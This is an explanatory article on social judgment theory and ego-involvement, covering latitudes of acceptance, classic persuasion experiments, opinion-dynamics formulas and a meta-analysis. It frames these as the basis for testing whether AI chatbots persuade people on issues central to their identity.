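# Ego-involvement and AI persuasion: do chatbots change opinions on the issues people care about most?

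## What are latitudes of acceptance, and what is ego-involvement?

Social judgment theory is a social psychology theory of persuasion. Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set it out in 1961, and Carolyn Sherif, among others, developed it over the next decade. According to the theory, people compare a message with the position they already hold, and this comparison determines whether they change their minds. People who see an issue as part of who they are should find more positions objectionable and so be harder to persuade. The early evidence came mostly from small groups of students. Chatbots built on large language models (AI systems that learn to write from large amounts of text) can argue individually with thousands of people, so researchers can now use them to test the theory on the issues people care about most.

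To illustrate the theory's basic terms, suppose a city is considering a ban on private cars in its centre. A researcher gives Maria, a resident, nine statements about the ban, lettered A to I. Statement A is that the ban is absolutely essential, E is that it is hard to decide either way, and I is that it is absolutely essential to keep the streets open to cars. The other six are steps between these positions. Maria finds B the most acceptable, but she could also accept A or C. She objects to G, H and I. She has no view on D, E and F, or none she wants to give.

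Maria's *anchor* is B, the position she finds most acceptable. Her *latitude of acceptance* is the anchor plus every other position she finds acceptable, which makes it A, B and C. Her *latitude of rejection* is all the positions she finds objectionable, and her *latitude of non-commitment* is all those she neither accepts nor rejects. Her neighbour Tomas also picks B and accepts A and C, but he objects to everything else on the list.

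| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | accepts | anchor | accepts | neither | neither | neither | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Tomas | accepts | anchor | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

A single-question opinion poll would record the same view for both of them. Roger Nebergall, who worked with the Sherifs, objected to single scores for this reason in an essay that Sereno and Mortensen (1970) reprinted in *Foundations of Communications Theory*. He argued that people with the same score can differ in how easily they change, in which direction, and in how they understand what someone tells them.

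That last difference involves two errors of perception. If a councillor proposes closing the centre only at weekends, which is close to what Maria wants, she will tend to hear the proposal as closer to her view than it is. This is *assimilation*. If another councillor defends the motorist, she will tend to hear his position as further from hers than it is, which is *contrast*. Both terms describe how a person perceives a message, not whether it changes their opinion.

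The idea came from experiments on the perception of weight. Sherif, Taub and Hovland, in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, had six students lift weights of 55 to 141 grams and rate each one from 1 to 6. In later sessions the students first lifted an anchor weight, which the experimenters told them to call a 6, and then the weight they had to judge. When the anchor weighed 141 grams, the same as the heaviest weight in the set, the ratings shifted up towards it. When the anchor was much heavier, up to 347 grams, the ratings shifted down and bunched at the light end. On a social issue, the person's own position serves as the anchor. The analogy is imperfect because a weight can be measured on a scale, whereas researchers have to rely on other people's judgments to place a speech.

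### Measuring latitudes

Maria's task is a shortened version of the *method of ordered alternatives*, which Markley describes in *Latitude of Rejection*. People receive a booklet of four sheets, each listing the same statements (typically nine) in order from one extreme to the other. On the first sheet they mark the statement they find most acceptable, and on the second any others they find acceptable. On the third they mark the statement they find most objectionable, and on the fourth any others they object to. They don't have to mark every statement, and the ones they leave blank make up the latitude of non-commitment.

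Muzafer Sherif, in *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, reported how 406 students responded to such a booklet around the time of the 1956 US presidential election. Statement A was that a Republican victory was "absolutely essential from all angles in the country's best interests", and statement I was the same claim for the Democrats. The great majority of students whose anchor lay near either end rejected more statements than they accepted. Students in the middle showed no such clear pattern.

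The other technique is the *own-categories method*. People receive a larger stack of statements in no fixed order and sort them into as many piles as they like, running from one side of the issue to the other. After sorting, they label piles as acceptable or objectionable, and any pile they leave unlabelled counts as non-commitment. The number of piles is also informative, because Sherif's group expected people with a strong personal stake to use few. Such people, they reasoned, see little need for fine distinctions among views they reject.

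LaFave and Sherif, in *Reference scale and placement of items with the own categories procedure*, had 317 students in the American Southwest and South sort 25 statements on racial segregation into piles. Only 7% of the Black students, who attended a university in a city with fully segregated public schools, made five or more piles, compared with 23% of members of a white fraternity known for its attachment to southern traditions and 36% of other white students. Over 87% of the Black students and 59% of the fraternity members accepted fewer statements than they rejected, while the other white students more often accepted at least as many as they rejected.

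These results fit the theory, but the Black students both had the greatest personal stake in segregation and held strongly integrationist views. Either fact could explain why they rejected so much.

### What makes an attitude ego-involved

*Ego-involvement*, or involvement for short, is how much an attitude is part of a person's self-image. The idea goes back to Muzafer Sherif and Hadley Cantril, who wrote in 1947 of attitudes that a person experiences as "belonging to me, as being part of me" (quoted in Johnson and Eagly, 1989, *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*). Sherif gave the example of a Baptist, who tells people he is a Baptist rather than that he has formed a positive opinion of a particular church and therefore prefers it, and who is hurt by a rude remark about the church.

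Other psychologists have since used "involvement" to mean different things, and Johnson and Eagly distinguish three. The first is having a stake in an outcome, as students do when they hear that their university may introduce a new final examination, even if examination policy has nothing to do with who they are. The second is concern about making an impression, which people may feel when they expect to discuss their opinion with others. The third, which Johnson and Eagly call value-relevant involvement, is the tie between an attitude and a person's enduring values. Only the third corresponds to what Sherif's group meant.

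For Sherif's group, much of this sense of self came from the groups people belong to. In *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, a study by Sherif, Kelly and colleagues, an observer spent 14 months in a large high school watching seven circles of girls and ranked the circles by how much they cared about appearance and about life after graduation. Forty-eight of the girls then sorted drawings of clothes and hairstyles, possible futures, and meaningless shapes into piles. The more a circle cared about a subject, the fewer piles its members made for it (the rank correlations were 0.93 for appearance and 0.96 for the future). Seven circles is a small sample, but the observer ranked them before the girls sorted any drawings.

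Sherif and colleagues distrusted people's own ratings of how much they cared about an issue, because people tend to rate highly whatever sounds important. In one of their pilot studies, women students rated educational achievement above the civil rights of Black Americans as a personal concern. But when they sorted statements, they made the most piles and rejected the fewest statements on education, which suggested low involvement. The researchers later invited students to activities on these subjects and called those who stayed away. About 49% of those invited on civil rights eventually came to a meeting or an appointment, compared with 38% for education. The sorting predicted behaviour better than the ratings did, at least for these two topics.

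### Involvement, extremity and certainty

Researchers often use *attitude strength* to cover how important an attitude is to someone, how certain they are of it, and how extreme and stable it is. These qualities often go together. Committed people tend to stand near one end of an issue, and Markley noted that involvement and extremity are hard to separate in practice. Finding people who care a great deal but hold a moderate view helps to tell the two apart.

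Beck and Nebergall found such people in Texas during the 1966 Senate campaign. Many Democrats there supported a candidate only half-heartedly or could not decide. Some withdrew from politics, while others stayed active. According to Sherif and colleagues, the active moderates and undecided voters rejected about as many positions as people with extreme views did. The inactive ones rejected few positions and left many open. Both groups were in the middle, so extremity cannot explain the difference.

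Nebergall's essay describes two kinds of neutral people. One has no interest in the issue and tolerates most positions on it. The other opposes both extremes, and may be unable to decide about an issue that matters greatly to him. In the car-ban example, both might choose statement E, for opposite reasons. Carolyn Sherif, in *Comment on Interpretation of latitude of rejection as an 'artifact'*, adds that many moderates reject five or more statements out of nine, as the typical extremist does. She was replying to Markley, who had argued that people near one end of a scale reject more statements partly because more of the scale lies between them and the other end.

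Sherif and colleagues also report the opposite comparison, between people who are equally extreme but differ in involvement. They describe a study from the late 1960s of two student organisations, the left-wing Students for a Democratic Society and the conservative Young Americans for Freedom. Members of both agreed that the flow of American gold into foreign hands endangered the economy, and similar shares took one of the two most extreme positions (65% and 75%). Only the conservatives discussed the subject at their meetings. On a nine-centimetre line, the left-wing students placed politicians they did not find credible an average of 2.3 centimetres from their own position, while the conservatives placed them 4.8 centimetres away. We would expect this difference if involvement increases contrast, but the two groups probably had different politicians in mind, some of whom may really have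 stood further away.

Attitude extremity is an unreliable substitute for involvement. *Attitude Extremity and Latitudes of Acceptance, Rejection and Indifference*, a study of 87 male college students, found only some of the links that the theory predicts between extremity and the size of the latitudes. The results also changed with the scale used to measure extremity.

### Where involved people differ

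A favourable attitude is not the same as involvement either. Sherif and colleagues describe a study in which Gian Sarup asked Indian students in the United States to sort 50 statements about India that ranged from extremely favourable to extremely unfavourable. The students were generally well disposed towards India. Sarup asked them to do the sorting as a favour for his doctoral research on the "brain drain", and none of them knew that he was studying their involvement.

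Sarup began with two groups whose involvement he could establish without the sorting task. He used observation and reports from acquaintances to pick out ten publicly committed nationalists and ten students who took no part in Indian affairs. He then tested nearly all the Indian students at one large state university, 67 in total. He classed students as more involved if they rejected more statements than they accepted and left open combined.

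| Students | Number | Piles | Accepted | Rejected | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed nationalists | 10 | 3.0 | 16.0 | 30.3 | 3.7 |
| Inactive students | 10 | 4.6 | 21.9 | 14.9 | 13.2 |
| More involved | 27 | 2.9 | 17.4 | 31.0 | 1.6 |
| Less involved | 40 | 4.5 | 19.4 | 16.2 | 14.3 |

The gap in rejection between the 27 and the 40 is partly built in, because Sarup used rejection to divide them. But his rule did not determine whether a student who rejected 31 of the 50 statements would accept very few or leave very few open. In this sample, almost all the difference was in non-commitment, and the numbers accepted did not differ significantly. The comparison of nationalists with inactive students does not have this built-in gap. Rejection and non-commitment again differed clearly, by about 15 and 10 statements. Acceptance differed by about six, which could be chance with ten people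 in each group.

Many summaries of the theory instead emphasise a narrower latitude of acceptance. O'Keefe's encyclopedia entry, *Social Judgment Theory*, gives the example of someone whose mother has cancer and who hears an appeal from a cancer charity. O'Keefe writes that this person will have a smaller latitude of acceptance than someone with no connection to the disease. The emphasis goes back to Muzafer Sherif himself, who wrote of people with extreme views and "narrow latitudes of acceptance". Johnson and Eagly's summary, in which high involvement goes with a wide latitude of rejection and little or no latitude of non-commitment, fits Sarup's numbers better. Involvement may still narrow acceptance somewhat, as ten nationalists are too few to rule this out. Sarup's clearest finding is that involved people have already made up their minds about positions that others leave open, and have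 mostly rejected them.

The two sets of students did not differ significantly in how favourable they were to India or in how desirable they thought it was as a place to live. The more involved students ranked their nation higher among their concerns, just below family and about level with humanity, and thought India had more right to expect its students to return. They were also more certain about some aspects of its future, such as whether it would remain a secular state. Involvement and certainty therefore went together to some extent, but Sarup's questions about certainty concerned what would happen to India, and a person can identify deeply with a country while being unsure of its future.

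### How a persuasion experiment works

To test whether involved people are harder to persuade, researchers need a control group to measure persuasion against. In one of the studies Sherif and colleagues report, Bennett Tittler had 255 students fill in ordered-alternatives booklets on four topics. About two weeks later, roughly half of them, chosen at random, read short messages that argued against their positions. The rest read about unrelated matters, such as flu vaccine or the design of shotgun stocks. Everyone then filled in the booklets again.

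One of the topics was whether an unknown comedian called O'Keefe would succeed. Of the students who read an argument against their view, 78.1% moved towards the other side, but so did 28.5% of the students who had read nothing about O'Keefe. People can move without reading an argument because their answers vary slightly from day to day, and some guess what the researcher hopes to see. The argument's effect is therefore only the difference between the two groups, 49.6 percentage points.

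Tittler counted the people who shifted, but many newer experiments measure how far opinions shift, usually in *points* on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose residents who oppose the car ban talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and their support afterwards averages 46, while a control group that talked about something else averages 40. The *persuasive effect* is 6 points. All of the residents may have moved by 6 points, or one in ten may have moved by 60 while the others did not move, so the result does not mean that 6% of them changed sides.

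A *moderator* is a trait of the person or the issue that makes the effect larger or smaller. To test involvement as a moderator, researchers estimate the effect separately for more and less involved people, each against its own control group, and compare the results. If the chatbot moves the less involved residents by 8 points and the more involved by 3, the effect is 5 points smaller among the more involved. Residents are randomly assigned to talk to the chatbot about the ban, so both numbers are fair estimates of the conversation's effect. But involvement is not randomly assigned. More and less involved people may also differ in their knowledge of the issue and the extremity of their views, and any of these could explain the 5-point difference.

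## How far should an opinion move, according to the theory?

Social judgment theory predicts that the effect of a message depends on *discrepancy*, the distance between a person's position and the position the message argues for. If a resident's support for the car ban is 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 and a chatbot argues for 55, the discrepancy is 25 points. Opinion change should at first grow with discrepancy, because people who already hold a view close to the message's position have little room to move toward it.

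Opinion change should rise with the discrepancy between a message and a person's anchor up to a turning point, then fall. Muzafer Sherif argued that people react to a message's distance from the edge of their latitude of acceptance as well as to its distance from their anchor. They tend to assimilate a message near that edge, and he expected this to make them easier to influence. If the message falls well beyond the edge, they contrast it, and it irritates them. Change may even drop below zero, so that people end up further from the message than they began. This is called *backfire*, or the boomerang effect in older texts.

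Involvement should bring the turning point closer, because involved people object to more positions and a message does not have to go as far before it reaches one of them. Sherif also made a broader prediction, that more involved people would be less susceptible to short-term persuasion "regardless of the discrepancy of the position presented" (quoted in Huet and Mathias, 2018, *Few Self-Involved Agents Among Bounded Confidence Agents Can Change Norms*). A closer turning point alone would still let involved people move as much as anyone else when a message is close to their view, but under the broader prediction they would move less even then.

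### Where the theory is vague

Accounts of the theory differ on how large a discrepancy between a message and a person's own view produces the most opinion change. The encyclopedia entry *Social Judgment Theory* puts it at small to moderate. It also treats assimilation as an obstacle to change, whereas Sherif thought it helped. Both could be right about different messages. People have no reason to change their view if they hear a message as a restatement of it, but they may accept a somewhat different proposal if they hear it as reasonable.

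The theory is least settled on the latitude of non-commitment. A First Look, the website of a communication theory textbook, notes that Sherif was unclear about how people judge messages that fall there. In *Moderate and Polarized Opinions. Using Empirical Data for an Agent-Based Simulation*, Stefanelli and Seidl (2014) include it among the areas where opinions are more likely to change. In *Social Judgment Theory Based Model On Opinion Formation, Polarization And Evolution*, Chau, Wong and colleagues (2014) expect little change there except near its borders, and think the most effective message lies close to the border with the latitude of acceptance.

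The more important disagreement is over whether the theory predicts backfire, in which a message in the latitude of rejection pushes people further away, or only that people dismiss the message and keep their opinion. Sherif wrote only that an irritated listener "may even become more uncompromising", and that he suspected a link with the boomerang effects that researchers had seen in propaganda. Chau and colleagues call backfire perhaps the most controversial part of the theory and note that some psychologists doubt it exists. Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014) write in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* that experiments did not confirm the early idea that messages in the latitude of rejection cause backfire. They associate backfire more with emotion, for example when a message contains insults or when people have already announced their opinion in public.

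Even on the strong reading, an opposing argument does not always backfire. The messages in Tittler's study were only moderately distant from students' positions, and Sherif and colleagues neither expected nor found backfire. Finding no backfire counts against the strong reading only if the message fell within people's latitude of rejection.

### A rule for calculating the shift

To get numbers out of the theory, we need a formula. The best-known one comes from opinion dynamics, a field in which researchers simulate how views spread through a population. Jager and Amblard (2004), in *Uniformity, Bipolarization and Pluriformity Captured as Generic Stylized Behavior*, proposed it more than forty years after Sherif and Hovland's book. Each simulated person has an acceptance threshold U and a rejection threshold T, both measured as distances from their current opinion. If d is the discrepancy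 and m is a fraction between 0 and 1, then:

- if d is less than U, the person moves m × d towards the message;
- if d is between U and T, the person does not move;
- if d is greater than T, the person moves m × d away from the message.

Jager and Amblard represent high involvement by setting T at or only slightly above U, which leaves almost no latitude of non-commitment. Converted to a 100-point scale, U is 20 and T is 30 in the simulation they label as high involvement, and U is 60 and T is 80 in another with much wider latitudes. In each simulation, 400 simulated people met repeatedly in random pairs. The high-involvement population split into two opposed camps, while the population with wider latitudes converged on a position in the middle.

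These outcomes follow from the rule and are not evidence about real people. Chau and colleagues also found that the camps people eventually form depend mainly on the thresholds and hardly at all on how far people move at each meeting. We therefore can't infer much from a polarised society about how much backfire to expect from one conversation. The rule is still in use. *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (Mou, Wei and Huang, 2024) includes it among the formulas for simulating ordinary social media users, while language models simulate the most active and influential ones.

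Suppose two residents, Lena and Ivo, both support the car ban at 80. Lena is less involved, with U = 30 and T = 70. Ivo is highly involved, with U = 15 and T = 35. Both have m = 0.2, so when they move, they move by a fifth of the distance.

Suppose a chatbot argues for 55, which is 25 points from Lena's and Ivo's starting position of 80. This distance is within Lena's acceptance threshold, so she moves 5 points, to 75. It falls between Ivo's two thresholds, so he stays at 80. If the chatbot argues for 30 instead, the distance is 50 points. That falls between Lena's thresholds, so she stays at 80. It is beyond both of Ivo's, so he moves 10 points away from the chatbot's position, to 90.

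The table adds a very close message and a very distant one. Positive numbers are shifts towards the message and negative numbers are backfire. The last column shows a rival rule, under which everyone moves a fifth of the way to the message, however distant it is.

| Distance of message | Lena (less involved) | Ivo (highly involved) | Rival rule (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
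| 50 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| 80 | −16 | −16 | 16 |

Lena and Ivo differ only at the middle distances, so an experiment that uses a single distance could find a large effect of involvement or none, depending on which distance the researchers choose. At 10 points both accept the message and move equally, whereas Sherif predicted that involved people move less at any distance. For the rule to match his prediction, Ivo would also need a smaller m.

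This may help explain an old conflict between laboratories' results. Sherif, in *On the Relevance of Social Psychology*, noted that some experiments found more change as the discrepancy grew, while others found the most change at moderate discrepancies. He attributed part of the conflict to differences in how involving the topics were. A laboratory that tested people like Lena at 10 and 25 points would see change grow from 2 to 5, while one that tested people like Ivo at the same distances would see it fall from 2 to 0. But this kind of explanation is too easy to apply after the fact, since almost any result fits some pair of thresholds. Researchers can properly test it only if they measure people's latitudes before sending the message.

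### The rival rule

The rival rule is a simple case of what Allahverdyan and Galstyan call the weighted average approach. A person's new position is an average of the old one and the one the message argues for, with more weight on the old. If a resident at 80 hears an argument for 55 and gives the message a weight of 0.2, the new position is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 55 = 75. An argument for 30 would move the resident to 70. Under this rule, involvement makes no difference, there is no turning point, and nobody moves away from the position the message argues for.

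Some experiments with human persuaders support a version of equal updating, so it is a serious alternative to social judgment theory. The two are harder to tell apart if the weight on the message can vary from person to person. Allahverdyan and Galstyan model this weight as smaller when people are more certain of their own opinion, and suggest that involvement has a similar effect. If Ivo's weight were 0.1 and Lena's 0.2, he would move 2.5 points at a distance of 25 and 5 points at a distance of 50, half as far as she would at any given distance.

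Finding that more involved people move less would thus rule out strictly equal updating, but it would fit social judgment theory and unequal averaging equally well. Those two theories make different predictions about more distant messages. Under unequal averaging, Ivo moves further when the chatbot argues for a more distant position, although never as far as Lena. Under social judgment theory, he should stop moving at a distance where Lena still moves toward the message.

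### Which latitude does involvement change?

In the worked example, Ivo has lower acceptance and rejection thresholds than Lena. This matches the claim by Sahasrabuddhe, Neuhäuser and Lambiotte (2020), in *Modelling Non-Linear Consensus Dynamics on Hypergraphs*, that involvement shrinks the latitudes of acceptance and non-commitment. But in Sarup's study, more and less involved students accepted similar numbers of statements.

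Under the threshold rule, the turning point is U, the edge of the latitude of acceptance. Maria and Tomas accept the same statements, so they have the same turning point. But Tomas rejects D, E and F, which Maria leaves open, so arguments start to backfire sooner with him. An argument for C moves them equally, while an argument for F leaves Maria where she is and pushes Tomas away.

On the weak reading there is no backfire, so under the rule Maria and Tomas would react identically to every message. Involvement would then have no effect, even though Tomas rejects twice as many statements. This odd result disappears if people can also move towards messages in the latitude of non-commitment, as Stefanelli and Seidl's account allows. Maria could then be persuaded by an argument for D or E that Tomas would dismiss. In Allahverdyan and Galstyan's model, too, change usually peaks in the latitude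 of non-commitment, and a person with less of it should reach the peak sooner. The prediction of an earlier turning point therefore depends on assuming either that involvement narrows acceptance or that people can be moved on questions they have left open.

### How large would backfire be?

The threshold rule probably exaggerates backfire. It uses the same fraction m in both directions, and backfire only happens at long distances, so the largest shifts in the table are all away from the message. Chau and colleagues criticise Jager and Amblard for this and use two fractions, 0.20 for movement towards a message and 0.05 for movement away. With these numbers, an argument 50 points away would push Ivo back by 2.5 points instead of 10.

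Chau and colleagues also tried a version in which backfire starts from zero at the rejection threshold and grows gradually beyond it. With the same fraction of 0.05, Ivo would move away by only about 0.6 points. They chose these fractions as plausible values and did not estimate them from data, but the choice greatly affects whether an experiment could detect backfire. Detecting a backfire of 2.5 points takes about sixteen times as many participants as detecting one of 10 points with the same reliability, so a study large enough to find the larger effect could easily miss the smaller one.

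The scale can also hide backfire. If Ivo started at 98 instead of 80, he could move only 2 points further from the message before reaching the top. This is a *ceiling effect*, a failure to detect change because people are already near the end of the scale. It is most likely among people with extreme views, who are often the ones researchers expect a message to backfire on.

### Moving a person in small steps

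So far each person has heard one message, but a chatbot can make a new argument at every turn of a conversation and adjust it to the last reply. Suppose it first argues for 70, which is 10 points from Ivo's position and within his acceptance threshold, and he moves 2 points, to 78. It then argues for 68, and he moves to 76. If it keeps arguing for a position 10 points from his current one, he moves 2 points each turn and after seven turns is at 66, 14 points from where he started.

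By the seventh turn, the chatbot is arguing for 58. If it had opened with that position, 22 points from Ivo's starting point, he would not have moved. Repetition alone does not explain the gain. If the chatbot had argued for 70 in all seven turns, each shift would have been smaller than the last, and he would have moved about 8 points in total.

The calculation assumes that Ivo's latitudes re-centre after every turn, so that once he has moved to 78, he judges the next argument from 78. The simulations assume this too, since they always measure U and T from a person's current opinion, but it is untested, and people may not revise what they find acceptable within a few minutes. If Ivo kept judging every argument by its distance from 80, he would move for three turns and then stop at 74, a total shift of 6 points, because the fourth argument would be for 64, which is 16 points from where he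 began. He might also see what position the conversation is leading him towards and react to that position.

In Allahverdyan and Galstyan's model, opinions change less abruptly. The model treats an opinion as a set of probabilities, so a person can give a little weight to views they mostly reject. In one calculation, someone who puts 98% on one option hears repeatedly from someone who puts 98% on another. The second message changes the listener's probabilities more than the first, and after that the effects shrink. An argument could therefore make a person more receptive to the next one before their stated position has moved much. This too is a result from a model, and researchers would have to test it by measuring people's latitudes before, during and after a conversation.

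If re-centring happens, involvement would slow persuasion without preventing it. Ivo accepts steps of just under 15 points, so he could move nearly 3 points a turn, while Lena could move nearly 6. A long conversation might then shift an involved person further than a single blunt message shifts an uninvolved one. The distance between the person's starting opinion and the chatbot's final position would also be the wrong measure of discrepancy, since the person may never have faced that whole distance at once.

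### Four predictions

The theory gives four predictions to compare with experiments:

1. **Smaller shifts at higher involvement.** The same message should move involved people less than others, at least at moderate distances. Unequal averaging gives the same prediction.
2. **An earlier turning point.** As messages become more distant, their effect should start to fall sooner among involved people. Testing this takes at least three distances, because two cannot show a rise followed by a fall.
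3. **Backfire for distant messages.** Messages in the latitude of rejection should push people away, and involved people should reach that point sooner. Only the strong reading makes this prediction.
4. **Little change from messages close to the anchor.** People should barely move when a message argues for nearly what they already think, whether or not they are involved. The rival rule implies this too, so a small effect at close range does not favour either theory.

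## Did involved people resist persuasion before chatbots?

Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran their best-known early persuasion experiment in Oklahoma, where many people felt strongly about prohibition. Jackman and Sherif's *Group processes and communication on the Prohibition Issue* described Oklahoma as the only American state with a complete ban on making and selling spirits. Five attempts to repeal the ban had failed since 1907. Carl Hovland, O. J. Harvey and Sherif (1957) played recorded speeches about the ban to "drys" from temperance groups and strict religious colleges, to a smaller number of "wets" who wanted repeal, and to students chosen without regard to their views.

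After a speech for the other side, the drys and wets changed their opinions less often than the other students, as the theory predicts. But they also held the most extreme positions, so the opposing speech was further from their own view. Their involvement, their extreme positions or that distance could each explain the result. Johnson and Eagly left the study out of their meta-analysis because its involved participants also started from different positions than the others.

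Bennett Tittler's experiment, which Sherif and colleagues reported in 1973, reduced this problem by using topics on which students held moderate views. Two topics came from earlier research and meant little to most students: the merits of the German general Paul von Hindenburg and the prospects of the unknown comedian O'Keefe. The other two had ranked high in surveys of similar students: choosing an occupation with an adequate income for men, and learning to understand and get along with others for women. Each message was 200 to 300 words long and argued for a position one step short of the extreme on the opposite side.

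| Topic | Moved after an opposing message | Moved after an unrelated message | Difference | Statements left open (of nine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation and income | 49.5% | 24.5% | 25.0 | 2.8 |
| Getting along with others | 58.5% | 36.3% | 22.2 | 2.6 |
| O'Keefe | 78.1% | 28.5% | 49.6 | 3.2 |
| Hindenburg | 80.1% | 35.6% | 44.5 | 3.5 |

The messages moved about half as many students on the involving topics as on the others. Students' answers changed by similar amounts without a relevant message (about 30% on the involving topics and 32% on the others), so this drift does not explain the difference in persuasion.

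Differences in prior knowledge might explain why students' attitudes changed more on the less involving topics. Students probably had no settled view of a comedian they had never heard of, for example. Sherif and colleagues acknowledged that students may simply have learned something from the messages on these topics, and suggested that "attitude formation" might be a better name for such change.

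Comparing men and women on the same topic avoids this difficulty. If involvement reduces persuasion, men should have resisted more than women on occupation and income, and women more than men on getting along with others. But the proportions of men and women who changed did not differ significantly on either topic. Perhaps both sexes cared about both topics, which would have made a difference unlikely. The sexes did differ on Hindenburg, where the message moved 57.5% of women and 31.3% of men after subtracting the change in the control groups. Women had also left more statements about him open. That fits the theory, although Sherif and colleagues thought the argument about his career might just have been more convincing to women.

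### Does change peak at a middle distance?

Tittler used one distance per topic, so his experiment could not show whether persuasion rises and then falls as distance grows. Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko tested for this pattern in *Communicator Discrepancy, Source Credibility, and Opinion Change* (1966). Students read an argument about how much sleep people need each night. The recommended amount ranged from eight hours, which is close to what most people believe, down to none. Some students read that the author was a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, and others that he directed a YMCA.

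Opinion change rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. It peaked at the message recommending three hours when the source was the YMCA director, and at the one recommending one hour when the source was the physiologist. A credible source therefore seems to move the turning point further out. But both turning points were very far from the students' own views, and the physiologist's influence dropped only when he recommended no sleep at all. Students may have rejected that message because it is absurd, whatever their latitudes. Sleep is also not an issue that many people tie to their identity, so the experiment supports the general shape of the curve but doesn't test how involvement affects it.

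Jonathan Freedman tested involvement and distance together in *Involvement, Discrepancy, and Change* (1964). Participants formed a first impression in a laboratory task, then received information that disagreed with it slightly, moderately or strongly. Freedman led some of them to believe that their first answer mattered a great deal. Those participants changed most when the disagreement was moderate, while the others changed more as the disagreement grew. The theory predicts this earlier turning point for involved people.

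But Freedman's participants had no long-standing attitude to defend. Johnson and Eagly consider his procedure closer to a manipulation of commitment, since it gave people a reason to stand by an answer they had just given. They also excluded the experiment from their meta-analysis because its "message" stated a position without arguing for it.

Alice Eagly and Kathleen Telaak measured people's latitudes directly in *Width of the Latitude of Acceptance as a Determinant of Attitude Change* (1972). They gave students messages on birth control at three distances from their own views. Students with wide latitudes of acceptance changed their views more than those with narrower ones. This is evidence that latitudes matter, but it supports the involvement hypothesis only if involved people accept fewer positions, which Sarup's study did not clearly show.

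Not every experiment found a turning point. In a thesis on how people respond to messages of different direction and intensity, Stanley Cohen found that people moved a constant fraction of the distance to the position the message advocated, as the rival rule predicts. The source made no difference. Confusion over the messages' positions is an unlikely explanation, because independent groups rated the messages beforehand and agreed closely about what each one meant.

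In their meta-analysis, Johnson and Eagly tested whether the effect of involvement depended on the distance between a message and people's own views. Whether researchers had called that distance small or large did not help predict how much involvement mattered. Johnson and Eagly did not count this against the theory, because one laboratory's "large" distance may be another's "moderate" one. Involved people may well have an earlier turning point, but the best direct evidence for it comes from an experiment that did not study ego-involvement.

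### Values, outcomes and impressions

Johnson and Eagly's 1989 meta-analysis combined 38 studies in which people received a message with supporting arguments and gave their opinions soon afterward.

Undergraduates took part in 34 of the studies and high-school students in the other four. For each study, Johnson and Eagly calculated the difference in persuasion between highly involved and less involved people, in standard deviations. A negative number means the highly involved people changed less. For example, if opinions after a message have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of −0.5 means the message persuaded the highly involved group 10 points less than the other group.

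The average effect across all the studies was −0.21, but the results varied far more than expected by chance. Much of that variation disappeared when Johnson and Eagly grouped the results by whether involvement came from values, outcomes or impressions. Two studies manipulated both outcomes and impressions, so they count twice. To compare strong and weak arguments, Johnson and Eagly collected every message they could obtain and had 182 students rate the arguments.

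| Involvement through | Results | All arguments | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 15 | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Outcomes | 20 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Impressions | 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

The theory's main prediction held for involvement through values, which is the kind the theory is about. Involved people changed their opinions less even when the arguments were strong, though good arguments narrowed the gap. The true effect may be weaker than −0.48, because the estimate shrank to −0.32 when Johnson and Eagly removed the three studies whose results differed most from the rest. Two of those three had compared messages on different topics, as Tittler did, which makes it hard to separate the effect of involvement from that of knowledge.

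Most experiments on outcomes concerned a change in university policy, and 11 of the 20 used the proposal for a new final examination. In the high-involvement condition, the examination would be introduced at the students' own university, or next year. In the low-involvement condition, it would be introduced at a distant university, or in ten years. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who made this design popular, argued that people with something at stake think harder about a message, so strong arguments prompt more favourable thoughts and weak arguments prompt more objections. The two effects cancel out in the overall average of 0.02.

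That pattern depended heavily on who ran the experiment. In studies by Petty, Cacioppo and others trained at Ohio State University, the effects were 0.56 for strong arguments and −0.58 for weak ones. Other researchers obtained 0.14 and 0.01, neither clearly different from zero. Johnson and Eagly found that the Ohio State group had not used a sharper contrast between strong and weak arguments, but they could not rule out that the group had made students feel more involved or had published fewer weak results.

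People who expect others to judge their opinion have a reason to stay near the middle, where a position is easier to defend. This may explain why they changed their opinions slightly less, whether the arguments were good or bad. The effect is uncertain because it comes from only five studies. In one of them, the resistance disappeared when the researcher cancelled the discussion participants had been expecting, so they may have resisted more because of how they would appear to others than because of what they believed.

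A single issue can involve people in all three ways. A parent deciding on a vaccine may worry about a child falling ill, about what other parents will think, or about a principle such as bodily freedom. If Johnson and Eagly are right, a strong argument should work better than usual on a parent worried about illness and worse than usual on one defending a principle. Researchers who asked only how much parents care about vaccination would put both in the same group.

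### One kind of involvement or several?

In *Involvement and Persuasion* (1990), Petty and Cacioppo objected to this division. They argued that personal relevance of any kind makes people think more about a message, and that other factors determine whether they think about it fairly. People whose values are at stake usually also know more about the issue and have more counterarguments ready. These differences could bias their thinking even if values are not a separate kind of involvement.

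The boundaries between the categories are blurred. Johnson and Eagly classed an experiment about raising tuition fees at the University of California as a study of values, although fees affect students' finances. They reasoned that the proposal had become a political cause, since students had marched on the state capitol to protest it. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) made students feel involved by telling them they would later discuss the topic. Johnson and Eagly count this as concern about impressions. Yet those students changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. This resembles the close attention to arguments that Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) expected when an issue has personal consequences.

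Johnson and Eagly defended the division in a reply published the same year, and much of the case for it was already in their original article. Researchers had used many methods to identify people whose values were involved, including latitudes, ratings of importance, choice of topic and experimental manipulation. Each method may introduce some other difference between the groups, but probably not the same one each time, so a critic would need several separate explanations for one consistent result. Weak arguments could not fully explain the result either, because involved people also resisted strong ones.

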